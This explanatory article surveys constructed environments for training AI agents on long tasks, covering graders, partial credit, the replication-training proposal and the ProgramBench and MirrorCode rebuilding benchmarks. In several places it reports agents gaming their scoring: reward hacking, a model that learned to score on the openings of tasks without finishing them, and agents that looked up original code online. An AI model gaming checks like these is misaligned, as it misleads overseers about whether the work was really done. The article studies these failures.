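# Constructed environments and reproduction tasks for training AI agents on long work

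## What a checkable end state is and why long agent work needs one

A constructed environment is an artificial setting in which an AI agent does a task and a computer scores the result. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Developers use these environments both to train agents and to measure them, and the market for them is now large. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Their respondents mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000.

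A checkable end state is a final result, such as a set of files, a database, a working program or a bank balance, that a fixed procedure can score without an expert's opinion. Automatic scoring depends on having one. For example, the procedure can run a program's tests to check a bug fix, or compare a spreadsheet summary of sales by region with a correct one. Much long professional work has no such end state. No test exists for whether a laboratory chose the right research direction, and the answer may take years to emerge. One response is to construct tasks that resemble long work but end in something a computer can check.

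### Agents, environments and rollouts

An environment has four parts: a starting state, a set of tools, rules for how the state changes, and a grader, which turns an end state into a score. In the bug-repair task, the starting state is a copy of the program's files with the bug in them, and the tools are a text editor and a terminal. The rules are those of the operating system and the programming language, which determine what happens when the agent edits a file or runs a command. The grader runs the tests after the agent finishes.

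Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formalize the same idea by modeling an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. Its main components are a set of possible states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function that returns a number. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. It sees only part of it, such as a directory listing or the answer to a database query, and has to choose its next action based on what it has done and seen so far.

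A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores each rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely. When the grader is an automatic check, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It took hold first in mathematics and coding, where checks were easiest to write. Barber and Denain's respondents now see growing demand for office-work tasks and for longer tasks.

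The approach comes from earlier work on simulated games, which have a built-in score. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) applied it to tasks on websites and stored the web traffic so that each site would behave the same way on every attempt.

### Three ways to score long work

A grader that inspects the end state ignores the actions the agent took to reach it. This suits agent work, where many sequences of actions can lead to the same correct result, and it makes scoring easy and repeatable. But the score is less detailed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWorld-Pro* that an agent that fails at the first stage of a task and one that fails at the ninth both receive zero if neither produces the final file. An agent may also reach the right end state in a way the task's author did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

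Wang and colleagues explore judging an agent's steps instead. They divided 305 desktop computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each and had people label every step of an agent's attempt. The labels recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. Annotators needed between 5 and 20 hours per task, and more than 5,000 person-hours in total. A language model can do the same labelling for about $250 in all, so the main obstacle is now accuracy rather than money. The best model judge scored 82.0 out of 100 for agreement with the human labels, while people scored 95.4. It was nearly as good as people at recognising that a subgoal was complete, which is a check on a small end state (94.3 against 97.6), but much worse at recognising whether a subgoal was feasible, which requires judging the merit of a move (61.9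 against 91.6).

Agent work in general probably has this difficulty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing success back to particular actions, contrasts agent work with mathematics, where a reader can often check one line of a derivation without the rest. The value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and often on what the agent does with the results twenty turns later.

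The third option is to ask a person or a model for an overall opinion of the finished work. Most organisations judge their employees' output this way, and it covers qualities that no test captures, but it is slow. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks drawn from real occupations, had experts in the relevant occupation rank work without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which is close to the human figure, but any single verdict is still quite noisy. Larger pieces of work take longer to grade. *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents reproduce published AI research, found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper, and introduced a model judge instead.

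Expert grading may be tolerable for a benchmark that runs a few times a year, but training needs far more verdicts. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office-type tasks with eight rollouts per task, or 2,904 rollouts per pass through the collection. At one hour of expert time per rollout, grading a single pass would occupy a full-time grader for about a year and a half. If each rollout contained a month of work, an hour would not be enough to read it. Mehta and colleagues instead used a short program for each task that reads the final files and counts how many criteria they meet.

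### Why length thins the training signal

Even with a perfect grader, a long rollout yields little to learn from. According to Zhang's survey, a school-level mathematics problem typically takes a model one turn and 200 to 800 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), while repairing a fault in a real software project takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In both cases, a pass-or-fail grader returns one result at the end. Simple training methods apply that result equally to everything the agent did, so in a failed run, a mistaken command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound decisions after it.

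The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes the problem in terms of information. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, and reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. The essay quotes the writer Steve Newman, who called "one bit of learning per month" a slow way to improve when discussing agents trained on month-long projects. These figures are upper limits, as the essay acknowledges, and a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a stray web comment. The argument therefore shows that long tasks provide little feedback for the time they take, but not that models cannot learn from them.

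The difficulty becomes more concrete in group-based training, now a common method for agents. Its best-known form is group relative policy optimization. The algorithm runs a group of G rollouts of the same task and compares each score with the others. For rollout i with score Rᵢ it computes an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training then makes actions more likely if their rollout has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure has one of about −0.58. If all four fail or all four pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

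Let p be the probability that a single rollout passes. If the rollouts are independent, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability that a group is informative is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that a group is informative is highest at p = 0.5. For small p it is roughly G × p, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so a task with one-tenth the success rate wastes nearly ten times as much training effort per useful group. The table gives this chance for groups of 16 and 64, and the group size needed for 95% of groups to be informative.

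| Chance that one rollout passes | Informative groups, G = 16 | Informative groups, G = 64 | G needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.997% | almost 100% | 6 |
| 0.01 | about 15% | about 47% | 299 |
| 0.001 | about 1.6% | about 6% | 2,995 |

Long tasks tend to sit in the lower rows. As a rough illustration, an agent that must get 100 steps right, with a 95% chance of success on each and no chance to recover, finishes the task in about 0.6% of attempts. Real agents usually do better because they can recover from errors. *PATS* (2026) derives the same result but warns that randomness in the environment and differences between tasks break the assumptions behind it. Very low pass rates are still a concern in practice, and several of Barber and Denain's respondents wanted tasks that a model already passes at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts.

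### Partial credit

Larger groups are one solution, but running 299 long rollouts per task takes a great deal of compute. The usual remedy is partial credit. The task's author divides the work into subtasks or criteria, and the grader awards the fraction that the agent has met. Two failed rollouts can then receive different scores, which gives the algorithm something to compare. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group fail, but each had a 10% chance of completing one subtask and otherwise completed none. Under pass-or-fail grading, all the scores are identical and the algorithm learns nothing from the group, whereas with partial credit the scores differ about 81% of the time.

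Mehta and colleagues had this problem with their model, which before training fully passed only 16.8% of tasks at least once in four attempts. When they counted partial scores, 82.7% of tasks produced some reward. The second figure somewhat overstates the benefit of partial scores, because their scheme also gave weak attempts a small reward for effort, such as making several tool calls and finishing normally, which an agent can earn without getting any closer to the goal.

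In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), one model invents tasks by acting in the environment. It saves the intermediate states it reaches as checkpoints for scoring a second model, which attempts the same tasks without seeing them. For the task "put a cooled plate in the cabinet", a checkpoint might be a cooled plate. On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications, the second model completed 59.67% of test tasks after training with checkpoints and 45.83% after training without them. Adding checkpoints also changed which tasks the first model invented, so the scoring alone may not explain the whole difference.

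Partial credit may teach an agent to complete the rewarded parts of a job without finishing the whole. Mehta and colleagues abandoned an early version that rewarded the opening stretches of a rollout, because the model became good at openings but did not finish the job. Partial credit also requires someone to define the parts of the job in advance and decide how to check each one, which is easier for some kinds of work than for others.

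### Four families of task

Most long tasks with checkable end states belong to one of four families.

In a rebuilt-software task, the agent has to write a new version of an existing program. It may run the original, called the reference program, but not read its code. The grader compares the two programs' outputs on held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. Replication training is the proposal to train agents on very many tasks of this kind.

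In a paper reproduction task, the agent has to repeat the experiments in a published study, usually from the text alone. PaperBench is the standard example. Because a study contains many separate pieces of work, the grader uses a rubric, a list of criteria that it scores one by one.

In a business simulation, the agent runs a small firm for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. The end state can be as simple as the money in the account.

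Sandboxed workplaces are isolated copies of ordinary office software that contain files, messages and databases. The agent gets an assignment that an employee might get, and at the end the grader checks how the files and records have changed.

In each of the four families, the task's author makes the result checkable by deciding in advance something that is often undecided in real work, such as what the program should do or which experiment is worth running. Even in coding, where checks are strongest, one of Barber and Denain's respondents observed that many solutions may pass the same tests while some are better engineered than others. This difference between checkable tasks and real work seems to matter for agents. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in November 2026 that models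 were still improving exponentially at some kinds of task, but when it asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. All four families therefore raise the question of whether a task keeps what matters about real work once its author has made the end state checkable.

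## The argument for training agents to reproduce existing work

Someone writing a task from scratch has to decide what the right result is, but can skip much of that work by asking an agent to reproduce something finished. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, proposed doing this with software on a very large scale and called the method replication training. They wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, which sells training environments to the leading AI laboratories, so they have a commercial interest in its conclusion. The essay contains no training experiment and relies on an analogy with an earlier model, an estimate of the work the method would need, and a list of skills that copying should teach.

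Barnett and colleagues compare reinforcement learning today to language modelling before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, developers usually trained a model on general text (pretraining) and then adjusted it separately for each task. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on so much varied text that it could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples, and it often beat models adjusted for those tasks. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning still produces narrow skills that fail in other settings, because laboratories train on a few kinds of environment. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar work. A month earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had blamed this narrowness on a lack of data rather than on the algorithms. They compared the current stock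 of environments to the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little to train GPT-4 even with enough computing power.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is sceptical of a related claim, that companies have so far trained on poor environments and that performance will jump once they obtain good ones. The claim is hard to test, since its supporters can blame any disappointing result on the environments.

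Replication training is a proposal to use existing software as a source of training environments, which could supply thousands of good ones. GPT-3 was trained on books and forum posts written for other purposes, and Barnett and colleagues point out that software is also abundant. In their version, the agent gets a detailed specification and the reference program, and must write a copy that behaves identically. They would start with small command-line tools that implement obscure hashing and encryption algorithms, then move on to websites, professional software and games. A task can also cover a single feature of a larger product.

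### How much work the method would need

Barnett and colleagues estimate how many tasks reinforcement learning would need if laboratories used as much computing power for it as they now use for pretraining. They measure tasks by the time a person would take to do them. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

1. They take the model's training set to be about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 3 million minutes, or 50,000 hours, which is about 5.7 years without a break. They round this to six years.
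2. They put the computing power used for reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run comparable to the largest pretraining runs would use about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as much.
3. If task time grows in proportion, six years becomes about 6,000 years.

They then suggest 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. To give an example that is not in their essay, 6,000 continuous years is enough time to rebuild about 130,000 programs that take 400 hours, or ten working weeks, each.

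Barnett and colleagues compare the total of 6,000 years to the effort behind single large products, including the operating system Red Hat Linux 7.1. This comparison understates the total because their years run day and night, while a person works only about 2,000 hours a year. Wheeler (2001), in *More Than a Gigabuck*, estimated that Red Hat Linux 7.1 took about 8,000 person-years to develop, so 6,000 continuous years is more than three times that effort.

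DeepSeek's documents also contradict the inputs. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the 600,000 figure is the number of worked answers that the model learned to imitate in a different stage of training. For reinforcement learning, the supplement lists about 80,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic, plus 66,000 general requests. The computing figure matches an estimate in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which took two settings from DeepSeek's earlier work and described them as its biggest uncertainty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives much smaller settings for R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone.

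| Input | Value behind the estimate | Value from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 600,000 | about 80,000 listed; about 208,000 implied by the R1-Zero settings |
| Problems per training step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per problem | 64 | 16 |
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Total rollouts | about 524 million | about 5.3 million |

These corrections have opposite effects on the estimate, since fewer problems means less task time at the start, while a smaller original run means a larger multiplier to reach 6 × 10²⁶. The size of that run is uncertain. DeepSeek reports about 101,000 hours of chip time for R1-Zero, which comes to about 1.3 × 10²³ operations if the chips were as busy as Epoch AI thinks they were in pretraining. Reducing Epoch AI's original estimate in proportion to the number of rollouts gives only about 6 × 10²¹. The method therefore gives anywhere from about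 4,000 to nearly 200,000 years, depending on which figures one uses. The top of that range is probably too high, because R1-Zero's answers grew longer late in training and so used more computing power per rollout.

The assumption that tasks must grow in proportion to computing power is also doubtful. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that future runs may use different group sizes or repeat tasks more often. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues studied how to divide computing power between problems, rollouts per problem and training steps, and found that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the budget. If a thousandfold increase in computing power included eight times as many rollouts per problem, the number of problems would need to grow only 125-fold, and the estimate would fall from 6,000 years to 750. The number of years is little better than a guess, but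 the estimate does support the weaker claim that training on this scale would need far more tasks than DeepSeek used.

### Why copies are easy to check

Software has practical advantages for training agents. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, notes that actions in software are cheap and take effect at once, and that compilers and test runners already exist. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), stated a more general principle: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

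- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can be checked at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Scores can rank solutions, rather than only pass or fail them.

Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to check. Checking code by reading it is slow, but once good test cases exist, a computer can check any number of attempts. If there is a reference program, a tester can run it on any input to get the right output. Replication tasks can then meet most of Wei's conditions, because the original program defines the correct output, computers can run tests in parallel, and the share of tests passed gives a graded score. How closely that score reflects quality depends on how much of the program's behaviour the tests cover.

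The blogger Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. With a reference program, they would agree on the right output for each input, though they might still choose different inputs.

As evidence for his law, Wei says that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also notes that researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. Karpathy makes a similar argument in *Verifiability* (2025) and is blunter about what it leaves out. He says that skills nobody can check automatically have to come from imitation or from generalization, and he writes "fingers crossed" about generalization. Replication training depends on that kind of generalization, since few people want an agent that can only copy programs.

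Barnett and colleagues expect exact copying to teach habits that are useful in other work. To copy a 10,000-line encryption tool, an agent has to read a long specification closely and implement it without errors. It also has to find and fix its own earlier mistakes, stay careful through what might take a person a month, and keep working when it could stop at something that only looks good enough. Encryption suits this because one wrong operation usually spoils the output, so a plausible imitation fails the tests. These predictions about what the score rewards are reasonable, but they do not show that an agent trained this way will be equally careful when nothing is checking its work.

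They also concede that comprehensive tests take substantial engineering effort to write, and that exact copying is unusual in everyday software work, although engineers do it when they move a program to a new platform or replace an old system. They doubt that replication training would lead to the full automation of labour, because an agent that can complete a complex program from a precise design may still be poor at management and at planning outside software. They see the method as a step towards whatever comes next.

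### The cost of each score

Wei's conditions cover the time it takes to check a solution, but not the time it takes to produce one. Karpathy addresses this by adding the condition that an agent must be able to make many attempts. Rebuilding a large program may fail this condition, because each attempt could take days even if the test suite runs in minutes.

In an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay on the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, the philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining with learning from pass-or-fail verdicts, which carry at most one bit each. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about three bits from each token, whereas a long agent task may take a million tokens to produce a single verdict. The maximum information per unit of computing power is therefore roughly a million times smaller for the agent task than for pretraining. Ord accepts that partial scores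 raise the limit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Even a replication task with 1,000 held-out tests has only 1,001 possible totals, so the total score carries less than ten bits.

Ord suspects that this makes training narrow, which would seriously weaken the GPT-3 analogy. Internet text taught models about thousands of subjects their developers never had in mind, while reinforcement learning has tended to produce specialized agents. When DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. Barnett and colleagues would answer that nobody has yet tried a sufficiently varied set of environments. Only training experiments can settle whether varied tasks would give agents general abilities in reinforcement learning, as varied text did for models in pretraining.

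The cost in money is easier to estimate. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu assume 64 rollouts per task, each producing 500,000 tokens at $15 per million:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If a laboratory reuses the task in five training runs, the total cost is $2,400. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would lower the cost to $120 per run and $600 in total. A 400-hour program would presumably need far more tokens per attempt than they assume, so neither total is a good guide to the cost of training on large rebuilds.

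Some of this computation is avoidable. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, report that generating rollouts uses more computing than any other part of this kind of training, and that standard methods waste many rollouts on tasks where every attempt gets the same score. They allocate rollouts more selectively. Another approach is to get more feedback from each attempt. The method in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) copies the environment partway through a software task, tries a different action from that point, and uses the difference in outcome to score an individual step. No person has to label the steps, and the paper's subtitle calls the rewards "free", but the extra branches raised training time from 188 to 321 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, an increase of about 71%.

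Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to Ord's related argument about the cost of running models. It notes that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Falling prices reduce the cost, but they do not change how many bits of information a score contains.

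A better reason to accept the inefficiency is that the most advanced models may have no more efficient way to improve. *SERA* (2026) makes this point even though it argues that reinforcement learning is unstable and too complicated for small teams. It says that training on examples from a stronger model is simpler but limits the student to roughly what its teacher can do. A laboratory with the strongest model has no such teacher, so it may have to choose between training inefficiently on scores and having no scores to train on.

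### Deciding what to build

An agent reproducing a finished product also doesn't have to decide what to build, an important part of real work, because the original developers already did. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil and colleagues list parts of an engineer's job that are hard to grade automatically, such as following the wishes of a customer who has no full specification in mind, writing code that others can maintain, and avoiding early decisions that are difficult to reverse. Matching a reference program doesn't directly test any of these.

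Wheeler's estimate of 8,000 person-years for Red Hat Linux leaves out the work of planning the software and setting its requirements, because the standard cost model he used starts counting after that work is done. The estimate therefore measures the effort of building software whose purpose somebody has already chosen, which is roughly what a replication task requires an agent to do.

More recent versions of the idea restore some of the missing decisions by withholding the specification. In *ProgramGym* (2026), a framework for training agents to rebuild programs, the agent must explore the reference program to learn what it does, then decide how to design its own version. This is closer to the work of an engineer who takes over an undocumented system. It still differs from working for a customer, because the agent can settle any question about the required behaviour by checking the reference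 program, while a customer may be undecided or ask for the wrong thing.

Research papers leave more for the agent to work out. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that repeating a study usually exposes details the paper did not specify, so the agent has to form hypotheses about them and test them. They compare this to the exploration in open-ended research. This is the best reply to the objection, and such work is a good deal of what researchers do day to day. However, the agent still starts with a question and a result that other people thought worth pursuing and publishing, so it never has to abandon a project because the question was poor.

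### The supply of originals

The stock of software is finite, but its volume is unlikely to limit the number of reproduction tasks. At 2,000 hours a year, the 8,000 person-years in Red Hat Linux 7.1 would make 40,000 tasks of 400 hours each, if the work could be divided that evenly. The stock had grown considerably by 2008. A Linux Foundation study estimated that Fedora 9, a later collection of Linux software, would cost $10.8 billion to build, compared with Wheeler's estimate of $1.2 billion for Red Hat Linux 7.1, though some of the difference reflects higher development costs. Closed commercial programs could add to the supply, since an agent never needs the original's source code.

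Good originals are much scarcer. A usable program has to run inside a sandbox, give consistent output and have behaviour that tests can capture. According to *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), most training environments for coding agents come from projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. This makes it hard to assemble a balanced range of skills, and people have to do extensive work to filter, check and package the projects. ProgramGym's automated process produced 1,648 environments, little more than 1% of the 130,000 programs in the earlier example.

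Smaller tasks are easier to produce in bulk. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's developers built more than 10,000 checkable environments from thousands of software projects in nine programming languages. Barnett and colleagues' forecast of training across thousands of environments therefore came true within about eight months, at least in number. But agents in those environments resolve reported issues in existing code, so the count is little evidence of how many whole programs are available to rebuild.

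One answer to the shortage is to generate the tasks artificially, as *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* does. This gives up some of the original appeal of replication training, which was that people had already made the material. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil and colleagues also warn that mass-generated tasks are less varied and give weaker feedback. They predicted that laboratories would come to prefer fewer tasks, made by full-time experts and costing a few thousand dollars per task. At $2,400 per task, 130,000 tasks would cost about $312 million. A laboratory that has discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year could afford that, so skilled labour may be a tighter limit than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is harder.

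AI systems could do more of the task creation themselves. On an archived recruitment page, Mechanize reports that it has already automated part of this work, and that its engineers write little code directly and spend most of their time instructing coding agents. The company expects its tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers, so the time saved may go into larger tasks rather than more of them.

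## Tests of agents rebuilding existing software

Two benchmarks released in 2026 test whether agents can do the kind of work replication training would involve. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench in May. Epoch AI and METR published the first results from MirrorCode in April and the full benchmark in June. Both count a task as solved only if the agent's program passes every test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the tasks in ProgramBench but 56% of those in MirrorCode. Much of the difference probably comes from the conditions the agents worked under.

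### How a rebuilding task works

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, turn open-source projects into tasks with the following steps:

1. The agent starts in an isolated container that holds the compiled reference program and its usage documentation, but not its source code or its tests. File permissions allow the agent to run the program but not to read it, which rules out recovering the code with a decompiler.
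2. The agent runs the program on inputs of its own choosing and observes what happens.
3. It designs and writes a new program in any language, along with a script that compiles it. It has no internet access, because agents that had it often looked up the original code.
4. It decides when the work is finished and submits it.
5. The grader runs held-out tests on the new program. Each test compares some visible behaviour with the original's, such as the text it prints, the files it writes, or its exit code (a number that reports success or failure).

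The grader never examines the code, so a copy can use different algorithms from the original and still pass. Its behaviour has to match very closely, however. Take an invented program that counts the words in a file and lists the most frequent first. Given a file containing "pear fig pear apple", the original and an agent's copy might print the following:

| Original | Copy |
|---|---|
| 2 pear | 2 pear |
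| 1 apple | 1 fig |
| 1 fig | 1 apple |

Both sets of counts are right, but the original puts words with equal counts in alphabetical order, while the copy puts them in order of appearance, so a grader that compares the full text fails the copy. If the documentation mentions only sorting by frequency, the agent can learn the rule for ties by running the original on a file that contains one, but it has to think of trying that. The same is true of how the original handles capital letters, empty files and missing files, and a large program has a great many such details.

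Yang and colleagues compare running the reference program to asking a product manager what the software should do in a given case. Choosing what to ask takes skill. The four models they studied most closely spent between 23% and 34% of their actions examining the reference program.

Exact copying is also hard for people. In an online discussion of ProgramBench, an engineer who had attempted MirrorCode tasks by hand did not recall ever getting a full score. One difficulty was that most programs have bugs, which an exact copy has to reproduce.

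### How ProgramBench gets its tests

ProgramBench has 200 tasks, which range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. The original programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code and range from 212 lines to about 2.7 million. The tasks have a total of 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

Nobody could write that many tests by hand, so Yang and colleagues had another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, write them. This agent has access to the source code, so it can measure which lines its tests have run and write more tests to reach the rest. It also reuses suitable tests written by the original developers.

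The main danger is a test that almost any program would pass. An automatic filter flags tests that check too little, such as only the exit code, and the agent revises them. The process then removes any test that the original program does not pass consistently or that a dummy program passes. Before this removal step, a dummy program passed an average of 3.7% of the tests written with the filter, compared with 18.5% without it.

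In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of each program's lines, while the developers' own tests ran 56.8%. Many of the developers' tests check individual functions rather than the whole program, so Yang and colleagues made a stricter comparison on 12 projects that had tests of overall behaviour. On these, the generated tests ran slightly fewer lines, 62.2% against 66.1%. Line coverage is a limited measure because a test can run a line without checking its result.

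Another problem is that tests written from the source code may cover behaviour that an agent without the source has no good reason to look for. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. Outside critics disagreed. In the task based on seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, they found tests for two commands that the agent's documentation did not mention. An agent could in principle guess the names of such commands, but failing to do so is weak evidence about its ability to write software.

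The company Vetto has since built a smaller alternative with 50 tasks. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes added controls for fairness, duplicate tests, faulty environments and opportunities to cheat. Vetto also thinks the format is useful for training, which is the purpose of *ProgramGym*.

### What agents achieved in ProgramBench

Yang and colleagues tested nine models with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. Each attempt had a limit of six hours and 1,000 steps. No model fully solved any task. A looser measure counted a task as "almost solved" if the copy passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, almost solving 3% of tasks, or six programs, at an average cost of $3.81 per task. Claude Opus 4.6 almost solved 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost solved 1.6%, although Sonnet cost about seven times as much per task as Opus 4.7. None of the other six models reached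 the 95% threshold on any task.

A score that requires a copy to pass every test can stay near zero while agents improve a great deal, and then rise quickly, so the zero is not as bad a result as it seems. If a program has 770 tests and a copy has an independent 99% chance of passing each one, it has only about a 0.04% chance of passing them all. With a 99.9% chance on each test, that rises to about 46%. These figures are only illustrations, because real failures tend to cluster when one missing feature causes many tests to fail.

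The models also differed greatly in how long they worked. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 17 and wrote nearly all its code in a single step. In 39.5% of its attempts, GPT-5.4 never modified a file after creating it. Across all nine models, agents chose to submit in 98.1% of attempts, so Yang and colleagues concluded that time limits had not constrained the agents. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect poor judgment about when the work was finished as well as limited programming ability.

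The code itself looked unlike the originals. Yang and colleagues compared the two for 207 copies that passed at least 75% of their tests:

- The median copy had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the original.
- The median copy had three code files, compared with 15 in the original.
- In the four models examined in detail, copies had between 10% and 29% as many functions, and the functions were longer on average.

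Models often put most or all of a program in one file. Missing features must explain some of the difference in length, since a copy could fail a quarter of its tests and still be included in this comparison. But the preference for a few large files is a design choice, and design, speed and memory use don't affect the score. A copy could therefore run far more slowly than the original and still get full marks.

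Models may also be poor at choosing a programming language. When Yang and colleagues required models to use a different language from the original program's, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did worse, but the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%. The models used Python more often under this rule, and some seem to have had more success with it than with the language they would otherwise have chosen.

Scores then rose steeply. One week after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task, and John Yang later discussed the benchmark in an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). On 13 May, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed GPT-5.5 with one program fully solved (0.5%) and 27 almost solved (13.5%). That run used the model's "xHigh" setting, whereas Yang and colleagues had run every model on its developer's default settings, so the improvement over GPT-5.4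 may come partly from extra reasoning as well as from a better model.

A snapshot of the leaderboard from 22 October shows 141 programs, or 70.5% of tasks, almost solved. This is far more than in May, so the May results are no longer a guide to what agents can do. The threshold for "almost solved" is passing 95% of tests, so a rebuilt program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still qualify.

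### MirrorCode

MirrorCode has fewer programs and gives agents more help and far more computing power. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, compression tools and bioinformatics software. According to Rein (2026) in *MirrorCode*, METR funded the work and helped develop it.

As in ProgramBench, the agent works offline from the original program and its documentation, but here it also sees roughly two-thirds of the tests. Epoch AI holds out the rest, an average of 34%. The agent can score its current code on the visible tests without ending the attempt, so it can fix failures and run the tests again as often as its budget allows. The held-out tests are meant to catch an agent that merely stores the right answers to the visible ones.

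The tests come from the original projects' test suites, real data and cases written with the help of a language model. Each program has hundreds to thousands of them. To pass one, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, including any error messages. The agent runs in a simple scaffold with a terminal and a text editor. The scaffold condenses the record of earlier work when it grows too long for the model to read at once, so an attempt can last for days.

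In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that this took 14 hours and cost $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the agent was about 6 to 49 times as fast.

The range is wide because Epoch AI estimated how long an engineer would need to rebuild gotree, rather than timing someone doing it. The time also depends on the goal, since a version that handled ordinary uses would take much less time than one that matched gotree's output in every tested case.

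The agent's best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which is a fair description of the software, but the agent did not solve gotree under the benchmark's own 100% threshold. ProgramBench would have classed the same result as almost solved.

A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raises a more serious doubt about what the benchmark measures, commenting that most of the programs are collections of standard functions with little overall structure, so an agent can divide the work into small pieces that language models already handle well. Gotree partly fits this description, since its 16,000 lines are spread over more than 40 commands, an average of fewer than 400 lines each. But the commands have to work on the same data and fit into one program, and keeping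 2,000 tests passing at once is still a long task. The objection is a reason not to treat two weeks of work on gotree as equivalent to two weeks on a program whose parts all depend on one another.

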